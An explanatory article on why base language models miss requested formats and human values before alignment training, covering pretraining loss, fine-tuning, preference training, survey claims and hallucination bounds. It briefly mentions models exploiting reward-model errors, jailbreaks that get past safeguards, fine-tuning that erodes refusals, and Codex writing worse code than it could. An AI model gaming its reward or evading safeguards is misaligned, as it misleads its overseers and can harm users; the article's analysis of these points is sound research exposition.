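# Why language models miss required formats and human values before alignment training

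## Base models, required formats and human values

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Developers create a base model by pretraining, which means adjusting the model's numerical parameters on a vast collection of web pages, books and code until its predictions fit that text well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are base models that have gone through alignment training, which makes them follow instructions and keep to accepted norms. Without it, a model often fails to answer in the format a user asked for and may produce text that most people would condemn.

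In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the same prompt to two OpenAI models: GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and InstructGPT, the same model after alignment training. The prompt, in French, asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French instead of a story. They were about a child who ends up inside a tale about the gods, a young man who has an adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. InstructGPT wrote the story, beginning with a lost and exhausted frog that needs a time machine.

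Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate this failure, but they did not hand-pick the outputs. They add that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting. One chosen example cannot show how often the failure happens, but it does show what kind of failure it is. GPT-3's output is fluent and on topic, and it is what would come next on a page of writing exercises.

### How a base model produces text

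A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller shares to thousands of others. During pretraining, the software compares each prediction with the token that follows in the text and changes the parameters to make that token more probable. Training reduces the loss, which for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If *p* is 8%, the loss is about 2.5; if *p* is 80%, it is about 0.2. The formula has no term for a user, a request, or whether the text is true or decent.

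The software generates text by picking one token from the predicted distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. Picking a token this way is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, by raising every probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. The ratio of the probabilities of "participants" and "women", originally 8 to 6, becomes 16 to 9 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 8 to 7 at a temperature of 2. Because sampling involves chance, the same base model may answer a question on one run and go off topic on the next.

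Text generation ends when the model outputs a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Barolo explains that developers put the stop token at the end of every training text, so a base model learns to produce it where a document ends. A one-sentence answer is seldom a whole document, so pretraining does little to teach the model to stop after one.

Assistants get extra structure from a chat template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the template wraps each message in special markers that give its role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The wrapped text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a model trained on this layout continues with a reply and then closes the turn. An ordinary base model has no such layout. According to Lambert, it has only a few special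 tokens, for the beginning of a text, its end and padding. Plain words can serve some of the same purposes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) labelled the speakers in ordinary text and used the label for the human's next turn as the signal to stop.

### The two main kinds of alignment training

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. The loss is still −log *p* per token, but developers usually count it only over the response, so that the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users ask. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, the reader fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter base model from the Allen Institute for AI on a small set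 of human-written answers. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives concise answers to the same prompts and ends them with the stop token.

A demonstration contains one good response and no information about which of two responses is better. Preference training supplies that information. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores. The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability:

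P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce responses that scored higher. A penalty kept it close to the supervised version, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. Developers now add further stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check.

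Alignment training took far less computation than pretraining in the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10^15 operations a second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60.

### What counts as a required format

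A user who types a request expects, without saying so, that the response will answer the request instead of continuing it and will stop when the answer is complete. The user may also state constraints on the response's form, such as a length, a layout, or valid JSON (a notation for structured data that other software can read).

A model can meet one of these demands and fail another. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, an amendment to a convention on plant varieties, and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built on Llama 3.1, gave the name and Bush's dates in office and stopped. The base model reasonably completed the unfinished sentence but failed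 to stop there.

Stated constraints are harder for every kind of model to follow. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed constraints such as a two-paragraph limit more often than GPT-3 did, but it got worse when a prompt combined several, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. A broken constraint alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks alignment training.

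In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write that base models given a question tend to repeat it, make up further questions, add related context, or answer in a way that people do not want, for instance incoherently or with too little help. Lin and colleagues offer this list as background to their prompting method and do not say how often each response occurs.

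Lambert writes that a base model asked for the capital of France might invent further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced a new question about what one can learn from socks, an answer about the essence of enlightenment, and then another question. InstructGPT answered the original question with several theories about why people might need to eat socks. Its response had the right format but accepted a false premise, which is a different kind of fault.

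### What counts as human values

"Human values" is a much vaguer phrase than "required format", and researchers tend to use more specific criteria. Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of confidence (80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true), and does not misrepresent its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

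Helpfulness overlaps with format. A model that responds to a question with more questions has not attempted the task, so its response is both unhelpful and badly formatted. Honesty and harmlessness depend less on format, since a well-formatted answer can still be false or cruel.

This is one working definition among several, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The criteria are ambiguous, they conflict when one person wants help hurting another, and what people consider harmful varies across cultures. Askell and colleagues also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them. They connect the three criteria to a more general idea, that one agent is aligned with another to the degree that both rank outcomes in the same order. They leave open whose ranking an assistant should follow.

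In practice, somebody has to choose whose preferences a model is trained to follow. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

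Claims that a base model fails to reflect human values often rest on narrow proxies for those values. Honesty depends on what a model "believes", which Ouyang and colleagues could not inspect, so they measured whether its statements were true. They also stopped asking contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. Contractors instead judged whether an output suited a customer assistant, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it contained sexual or violent content.

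### What a model can do and what it does by default

GPT-3 could write a story about a frog, but it did not do so when simply asked. Much of the disagreement about base models comes from confusing what a model can do with what it does when asked, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) define capability and misalignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, their study of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. They count a model as capable of a task if some technique, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can get it to perform the task without adding a new ability. They call a model misaligned with its user's intent if it outputs one thing where the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can distinguish cases where the user wants one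 from cases where the user wants the other.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex by placing three solved problems before a new programming task. Codex wrote worse code when the earlier solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the difference was larger for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex was able to do better, since it did so after correct examples. It is less certain that Codex could tell when a user wants correct code, and the researchers assume that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the instruction. They also consider whether the buggy prompts simply confused the model, but think this unlikely because the public code in its training data is full of similar bugs.

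Very small features of a prompt can also change a base model's default behavior. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used prompts that ended in a JSON pattern for the model to complete with a decision. Base models put about 90% of their probability on tokens that named a decision, but the same models put less than 10% on those tokens when the prompt had a looser ending. A figure for how well a base model keeps to a format therefore means little without the prompt that produced it.

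To find out what alignment training changed, a study has to compare a base model with the aligned model made from it. Comparing GPT-3 with another company's chatbot would mix the effect of alignment training with differences in size, pretraining data and age. GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same architecture and, at equal size, differ only in the fine-tuning, so the contractors' preference for InstructGPT can be attributed to that training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* likewise compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models, each pair from a single provider, and excludes any pair whose two models turned out to be identical.

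Matching the prompts is harder, because the aligned model has a chat template and the base model has none. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which tested whether models can write out every acceptable answer to a question, first gave both models the same plain-text prompt with three worked examples. They did about equally well, with the base model scoring 0.384. The aligned model was then run in its own template and scored 0.417. The shared prompt is the better test of ability. Using the template shows how the aligned model performs in practice, but if a study reports only that result, any effect of the template will be attributed to training.

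*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave worked examples only to the base model, on the grounds that base models do not reliably follow instructions without them. One task was to write a list of 20 answers whose frequencies match a target. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the base model came within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and stayed below 0.20 on the other two. The aligned model came within 0.10 on all five. This is good evidence that most of the ability existed before alignment training, but it cannot show what the base model does by default, because that model had an example to copy.

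Even in a well-matched pair, the base model may have already seen assistant-style text in pretraining. Nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the outputs of other language models, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) relies on davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model that it likens to uncontaminated steel made before the first atomic tests.

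## What surveys and case reports claim, and what they rest on

Many readers first learn about this subject from survey articles, which summarise other people's research. These articles usually describe the faults of base models without comparing them with their aligned versions. The faults they usually list are misreading instructions, producing biased or toxic text, and inventing facts.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) write in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* that models such as GPT-3 are not always good at interpreting a wide range of instructions and may produce biased content or made-up facts. They cite no study for these claims. Because the claims are qualified with "not always" and "may", they would hold if a model failed once, so a reader can't tell from them whether GPT-3 ignores one instruction in ten or nine in ten.

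In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) add that a pretrained model may be unable to follow instructions because it was not trained to follow them, and that it may repeat biases from its training data. They also write that a model may still produce false, biased or harmful content after supervised fine-tuning, so on their account inventing facts is not limited to base models. They offer learning from human feedback as the remedy.

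In *A Survey of LLM Alignment*, Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a longer list of faults, including forgetting earlier parts of a conversation and missing sarcasm. They trace toxic output to harmful material in text collected from the internet. Their explanation of invented facts would make alignment training one cause of that fault. They write that if developers fine-tune a model on answers containing facts that were absent from its pretraining data, it will give definite answers to questions it has no information about.

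### A paragraph that spread

In the introduction to the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues give the standard list of ways language models often behave unintentionally: they invent facts, produce biased or toxic text, or fail at "following user instructions". They cite six works in support. Later they describe the work of Gehman and colleagues as a toxicity benchmark, that of Kenton and colleagues as a catalogue of behavioural problems, and that of Weidinger and colleagues as a thorough review of harms. They list the papers by Bender, Bommasani and Tamkin and their co-authors among works that document risks. They do not describe any of the six as a measurement of how often models ignore instructions. Their own study, in which contractors compared GPT-3's responses with InstructGPT's, is better evidence of that.

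The study supported some items on the list better than others. InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 and was slightly less toxic, but it showed no significant improvement on two benchmarks of social bias. That result does not prove that the two models were equally biased, but it also does not support listing bias, however serious, among the faults that alignment training removes.

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) has a paragraph in its section on alignment training that is nearly the same as one in the InstructGPT paper. It lists the same unintended behaviours in the same order: inventing information, writing biased or offensive text, and "failing to comply with user directives". The sentence before the list, on prompting a model with examples, also matches, as does the explanation after it, that predicting web text is a different goal from following instructions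 helpfully and safely. The paragraph contains no citation, although the same section later cites the InstructGPT paper for its training method. The two papers therefore count as one source for the claim.

Wang and colleagues list the same faults in a different order and in their own words, then discuss InstructGPT in the next paragraph. They may have taken the list from the InstructGPT paper, but the resemblance is too loose to prove it.

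Other works state the general claim without the list. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) are not inherently equipped to understand or prioritise human values, because they learn from objectives such as predicting the next token. Its example is jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to get past a model's safeguards and obtain material such as personal information. This example does not fit the claim well, because a successful jailbreak shows that an aligned model's safeguards are weak, and a base model has no trained safeguards to get past.

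### Worked examples without results

Xiao and Zhu support their claims with examples. In one, the prompt is an instruction to summarise a text in three sentences, followed by an article on the history of daylight saving time. They write that a pretrained model would likely continue the article instead of summarising it. In another, a user asks how to build a weapon, and a model without careful alignment may list the key steps. They do not report testing either prompt on a model, and they cite no study that did.

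The prediction about the article is plausible, but it depends on details of the prompt. Xiao and Zhu print the example with the labels "Instruction", "Input" and "Output". More article is a natural continuation if the prompt ends with the article, but a summary becomes much more likely if it ends with the word "Output", because the requested result usually follows that label. The last few characters can matter a lot, since the base models that named a decision after a JSON pattern rarely did so after a looser ending.

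The two examples also show opposite behavior, since a model that lists the steps for building a weapon has followed its instruction, while a model that continues the article has not. If base models nearly always ignored instructions, they would seldom give useful answers to dangerous questions, so their poor grasp of format would make them safer. If they nearly always followed instructions, the complaint about format would fail. Both complaints can be true of one model only if it follows instructions some of the time, and their importance depends on how often it does so in each example. Anyone with a base model could estimate those two rates by running each prompt a few hundred times and counting the outcomes.

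Xiao and Zhu describe it as a common understanding that models learn in pretraining what they need to understand instructions and produce responses, and that fine-tuning activates this knowledge. When they write that a model "would likely continue the article", they are therefore describing its default behaviour, although their remark that pretrained models "may not be able to" follow instructions sounds like a claim about ability.

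### Observations that surveys pass on

Wang and colleagues report one observation of a base model, taken from Honovich and colleagues (2022), who used language models to generate new task instructions and compared how well different models responded to them. The base model, GPT-3, did worse than text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with instruction training, because it often repeated itself or drifted off topic after giving the correct answer.

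GPT-3 was a true base model, so this is direct evidence, and it is more specific than the general complaint about misread instructions. In these cases GPT-3 gave a correct answer to the task it was set but did not stop there, and a program that cut off the text at the right place would have hidden the fault. Like the frog story, this shows what kind of failure happens but not how common it is, since Wang and colleagues say only that it happened "often". They also don't say how else the two models differed, so the comparison cannot show that alignment training alone fixed the problem.

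Stories from everyday use would not supply the missing rate either. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write instructions to train the first InstructGPT models, because customers seldom sent such prompts to the ordinary GPT-3 models. Users apparently phrased most of their requests in other ways, perhaps as text for the model to continue, which would have limited how often they could see it ignore an instruction. The stories also depend on which outputs people choose to publish, and strange outputs are more interesting to read about than dull ones.

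Some findings in these surveys count against aligned models. Wang and colleagues cite Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), who asked ChatGPT for jokes and found only 25 distinct patterns in thousands of samples. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF may weaken a model's handling of multi-turn conversations. They also describe a leaderboard on which fine-tuned models had higher accuracy but greater uncertainty. None of these findings shows that base models are better overall, but a survey on alignment may describe faults that alignment training does not reduce.

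Benchmark scores can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* reports that Galactica, a model from Meta, outperformed existing models on a range of scientific tasks. Galactica was trained on scientific papers, reference material and knowledge bases, which are far more selective than the open web. If toxic output comes from harmful web text, as Chang and colleagues hold, this selection should reduce toxicity. It is less clear that it would reduce invented facts. A model that has learned how scientific papers sound can produce a convincing citation to a paper that doesn't exist, and a high score on questions with known answers would not reveal this.

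### The challenge cases

Chang and colleagues also ran their own test. They collected instructions that people had given to models in real situations and sorted them under eight challenges. They then screened the instructions manually, sampled for diversity and filtered for difficulty, which left 50 per challenge, or 400 in all. They report accuracy as a grade of A (above 75%), B (50% to 75%) or C (below 50%).

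| Challenge | GPT-4o | o3 | Qwen3 | Qwen3 with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | C | A | C | A | C | A |
| Conversations with several turns | C | A | C | C | C | A |
| Inconsistent instructions | C | C | C | C | B | C |
| Instructions containing false information | B | A | C | B | B | A |
| Ambiguous wording | B | B | C | C | C | C |
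| Unstated intentions, such as sarcasm | C | B | C | C | C | C |
| Stable, factual answers | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Avoiding harmful or offensive content | C | A | C | C | C | A |

Of the 48 grades, 32 are C, but because of how the cases were selected, the table does not show that language models fail at most of what people ask of them. Chang and colleagues do not explain how they judged difficulty. If they kept the instructions that models tended to get wrong, that choice would itself produce low scores. The sample is also small. For a model that gets half of 50 instructions right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and a single answer separates a C (24 right) from a B (25 right).

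More importantly, Chang and colleagues do not name a base model among those they ran. GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have all gone through alignment training. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 exist in both base and aligned versions, but the plain names normally refer to the aligned ones. A C for an aligned model has at least three possible explanations. The fault may date from pretraining and have survived alignment training, alignment training may have introduced it, or the task may be hard for any current model. Telling these apart would require running the matching base models on the same instructions.

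All six entries in the row for stable, factual answers are below 50%. Chang and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts leads models to fabricate. The table doesn't rule out that this happened here, in which case the low scores would be a side effect of alignment training and a base model might have done better.

The two columns for Qwen3, with and without reasoning, come closest to a controlled comparison. A model using reasoning writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning, Qwen3 rose from C to A on long texts and from C to B on false information, while its other six grades did not change. Chang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have improved at avoiding harmful content, and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each earned an A in that category. But Qwen3 earned a C in it with or without reasoning, so something else in the training of o3 and DeepSeek-R1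 may account for their scores.

### Aligned models with the alignment worn away

If base models are rarely available, researchers might try to study them indirectly by removing the alignment from an aligned model. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They state without a citation that language models do not follow human values and that people can therefore misuse them. However, all five models in their experiments are chat or instruction-tuned versions, including Llama 2 Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct.

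Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model further on ordinary tasks, then asked it 700 harmful questions in 14 categories and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. Mistral 7B Instruct gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the questions before the extra training and 21.3% after training on clean examples of writing computer commands. This was the largest increase after clean training in the study. When the researchers mixed 1,500 harmful questions and answers into the same examples, the rate rose to 56.4%. Gemma 2B went from 4.6% to 4.4% after training on the same clean examples, and Mistral's rate fell to 9.6% after training to detect toxic text.

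These results show that further training can easily damage a model's refusals, but not how a base model would have scored. The harmful examples taught the models to answer dangerous questions as an assistant would, rather than returning them to their state after pretraining. The measure also favours models that cannot keep to a format. A base model that responded to a dangerous question with a list of similar questions would count as giving no harmful answer, although it had not refused.

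The researcher Jack Morris made a more direct attempt to recover a base model, using gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining followed by post-training for reasoning and tool use, which included a chat format called Harmony. The released model had therefore already learned to behave as an assistant. In VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*, Morris describes his result as a reversal of the alignment part of the training. He says the model no longer writes out its reasoning and is back to predicting the next token of generic text.

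According to the model's own page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a limited correction to some of them. A network's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. For a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all *d*² numbers. LoRA instead learns two thin matrices with 2*dr* numbers between them, where *r* is a small number called the rank, and adds their product to the original matrix. If *d* is 1,000 and *r* is 16, LoRA learns 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The correction for gpt-oss-20b had a rank of 16, changed only three layers, and had about 60 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion.

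The page describes the resulting model as fine-tuned "to function as a base model", but unlike an ordinary base model, it went through OpenAI's post-training and then a small amount of further training after pretraining. The page also warns that the model is a research prototype with no connection to OpenAI.

That history limits what anyone can infer from the model's outputs. If it refuses a request or answers in a list, the habit may be left over from post-training. If it writes something offensive, the source could be OpenAI's pretraining data or the text used for the correction. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower point that, by Morris's account, a very small change to the weights was enough to turn a model that replies into one that continues text. This does not show that a small change created the habit of replying, since a habit may be much easier to disrupt than to build.

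Researchers could check the method on models such as Llama 3.1, because Meta published both the base and the aligned versions. They could apply the same correction to the aligned version and compare its outputs with the base model's on the same prompts. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for gpt-oss-20b, because the company has not released the weights from before post-training.

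## Why predicting text does not by itself produce compliant answers

The pretraining loss shows why predicting web text and following instructions are different goals. Averaged over the training text, the loss is

L(q) = E[−log q(y | x)]

Here x is a stretch of text, y is the text that follows it, q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, and E is the average over the training documents. y is the correct prediction only because it came next, so a rambling forum post counts as much as an expert's answer of the same length.

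Suppose, for illustration, that a question occurs in many documents, and that a reply follows it in 25% of them and something else, such as another question, follows it in the rest. If the model assigns probability q to a reply, its average loss on this choice is −0.25 log q − 0.75 log(1 − q). The loss is 1.75 when q is 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.56 when q is 0.25. Pretraining would therefore push a model that nearly always replies towards replying only 25% of the time.

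The same is true of text in general. The average loss is the sum of the text's own unpredictability, which the model cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities q are from the text's real frequencies p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The divergence is zero only when q and p are equal, so the model with the lowest possible loss produces good and bad text in the same proportions as its training text.

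In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that base models fall short of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness because pretraining optimises them only to produce plausible text. This does not fully explain the shortfall, since plausible text is often helpful. How often depends on what usually follows a prompt like the user's.

### The prompt as the start of a document

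A base model has no record of where a prompt came from. A question might be the opening of a forum thread, one line of an exam, or the title of an article. If d stands for the kind of document, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) P(y | x, d)

P(d | x) is the probability that the prompt x belongs to a document of kind d, and P(y | x, d) is the probability of the continuation y in a document of that kind. Several researchers use versions of this formula. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) lets the hidden variable be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a mathematical task, and *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in language models, uses one term for each author's style.

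Suppose 25% of the documents matching a prompt contain a reply, and 60% of those replies are usable. The other documents contain no reply, so the model gives a usable answer 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a model can fail on most runs even when most of its replies are usable.

Constraints stated in the request lower the rate further. If a response has a 70% chance of meeting each of three constraints, independently of the others, it meets all three 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time. If this applies to the usable answers above, about 5% of all outputs are both usable and fully compliant. Without independence, the 34% could be anywhere from 10%, if no response failed more than one constraint, to 70%, if the same responses met all three.

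Lowering the sampling temperature does not reliably make a reply more likely. Suppose the first token determines whether the text becomes a reply, with a 25% probability for a token that starts a reply and 75% for one that starts a further question. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which cuts the reply's share to 10%. But if the other 75% is spread over fifteen first tokens with 5% each, the same temperature raises the reply's share to about 63%.

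The mixture formula also applies to harmful text. Millière describes a prompt that reads like the title of a manual for making anthrax at home. He expects a base model to continue with a plausible manual, which may be accurate if the training data contained the instructions. He does not report running the prompt, but the formula implies the same result, because a manual is the most likely document to follow such a title and the loss is computed the same way for dangerous and harmless documents.

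The formula is true for any way of sorting documents into kinds, so by itself it doesn't show how a neural network works. It explains a network's behaviour only if networks trained on unlabelled text learn to recognise what kind of document they are continuing.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas describes an experiment with an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of propositions, a second type believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten propositions from a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the new articles he sampled from it, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. These shares are close to the equal thirds in the training data.

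The network had also learned to distinguish the types of author. A simple classifier identified the type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time. It could therefore write like an A author on most attempts, but without a cue it did so only about a third of the time.

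Real text is much messier than lists of propositions. Andreas cites an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017) that comes closer to real text. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

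Both networks were far smaller than a modern language model, and Andreas acknowledges that real models infer the properties of an author less cleanly. He quotes an output from text-davinci-002 in which a narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her. No coherent author would write both, so choosing the wrong kind of document cannot explain every fault. That model had also been through instruction training, which evidently did not fix the problem.

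### How context changes the odds

If a base model fails because the prompt could belong to many kinds of document, then making the prompt less ambiguous should help. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. When a worked example appears in the prompt, the odds that the document is an assistant transcript change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(example | transcript) / P(example | other document)

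In an invented case, the probability of an assistant transcript starts at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98, and each example is 20 times as likely in a transcript as elsewhere. One example raises the odds to 40 to 98, a probability of 29%. Two raise them to 800 to 98, or about 89%. In practice, the second example would probably multiply the odds by less than the first. Pages of frequently asked questions also contain series of questions and answers, so a second pair is unsurprising there once one has appeared.

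*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) supports this idea by showing that a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt when the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden Markov models. These are simple processes that generate text while moving between unobserved states. Web pages are not hidden Markov models, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much of a real model's behaviour it explains.

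*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same reasoning to prompts laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, like those of Askell and colleagues. The model is still predicting text, but the dialogue layout makes a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

Examples can mislead a model in the same way, because they raise the probability of documents of similar quality. Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions, as the formula predicts for code by a programmer who makes subtle mistakes.

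It is less clear what an improvement after examples shows about the model's prior ability. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) describes the standard method, in which a prompt contains several inputs with their correct outputs, such as English sentences with French translations, followed by a new input. The model's parameters stay frozen, but Millière still regards this as a genuine, if temporary, form of learning. If he is right, some of the improvement may come from what the model learns from the examples, and only the rest from selecting something it could already do. A model can't learn much history from two examples of a question followed by a short answer, so selection is a safer explanation when the examples demonstrate a format than when they introduce an unfamiliar task.

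### Common errors and true statements

Predicting text also doesn't ensure honest answers. Many documents contain direct, well-formatted answers, and a prompt can lead the model to imitate them, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts a document, not whether the document is true. Millière describes pretraining as reducing the error between the model's prediction and the "ground truth", which here means the token that came next in the document. When a document contains a mistake, training therefore rewards the model for predicting that mistake.

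Suppose that 70 of 100 documents complete a sentence with a popular myth and 30 complete it correctly. The model with the lowest loss repeats the myth 70% of the time. A model that gave the true completion 95% of the time would have a loss of 2.11 on this choice, compared with 0.61 for the model that matches the documents. Adding more text with the same proportions would not change the 70% rate.

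Millière compares base models to the "bullshitter" described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who tries to sound compelling and doesn't care whether what he says is true. The comparison fits the training loss, which measures how well the network predicts text, whether or not the text is true. But the network may still contain information about what is true. Predicting a chemistry textbook requires different completions from predicting a page of folk remedies, and a network that does both well has to distinguish them somehow.

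Sampling can also produce an unlikely falsehood, which the model then builds on. Andreas imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to continue with "sentient". The most likely author is now someone who believes that rutabagas have feelings, so a good predictor will supply the sort of evidence such a person would offer, even though it is false.

### Errors from error-free text

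*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that cleaning the training data would not solve the problem. It proves that a well-trained base model will produce errors even if every training text is valid.

They start from an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given response is valid. Half of the test cases are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts a response if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_judge is the rate at which it misjudges the test cases, then

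err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own outputs land above the threshold and how often real text does.

The bound follows from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. The judge accepts an error only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of all errors that the judge accepts cannot exceed the model's probability of generating them. The judge rejects valid text when the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must generate such low-probability responses about as often as they appear in real text. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid text each count for half of the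 judge's score.

Birthdays are a good example because they can't be inferred from a person's name. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If the model misjudged 20% of the test cases and δ were 2%, it would generate errors at least 37% of the time.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues defend it by pointing out that if δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling would lower the loss. Training should make such a simple improvement. They also reprint an OpenAI result in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. This result supports the assumption but doesn't settle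 it, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing a paragraph.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on errors from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates how often a new question will be about something the data never covered. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

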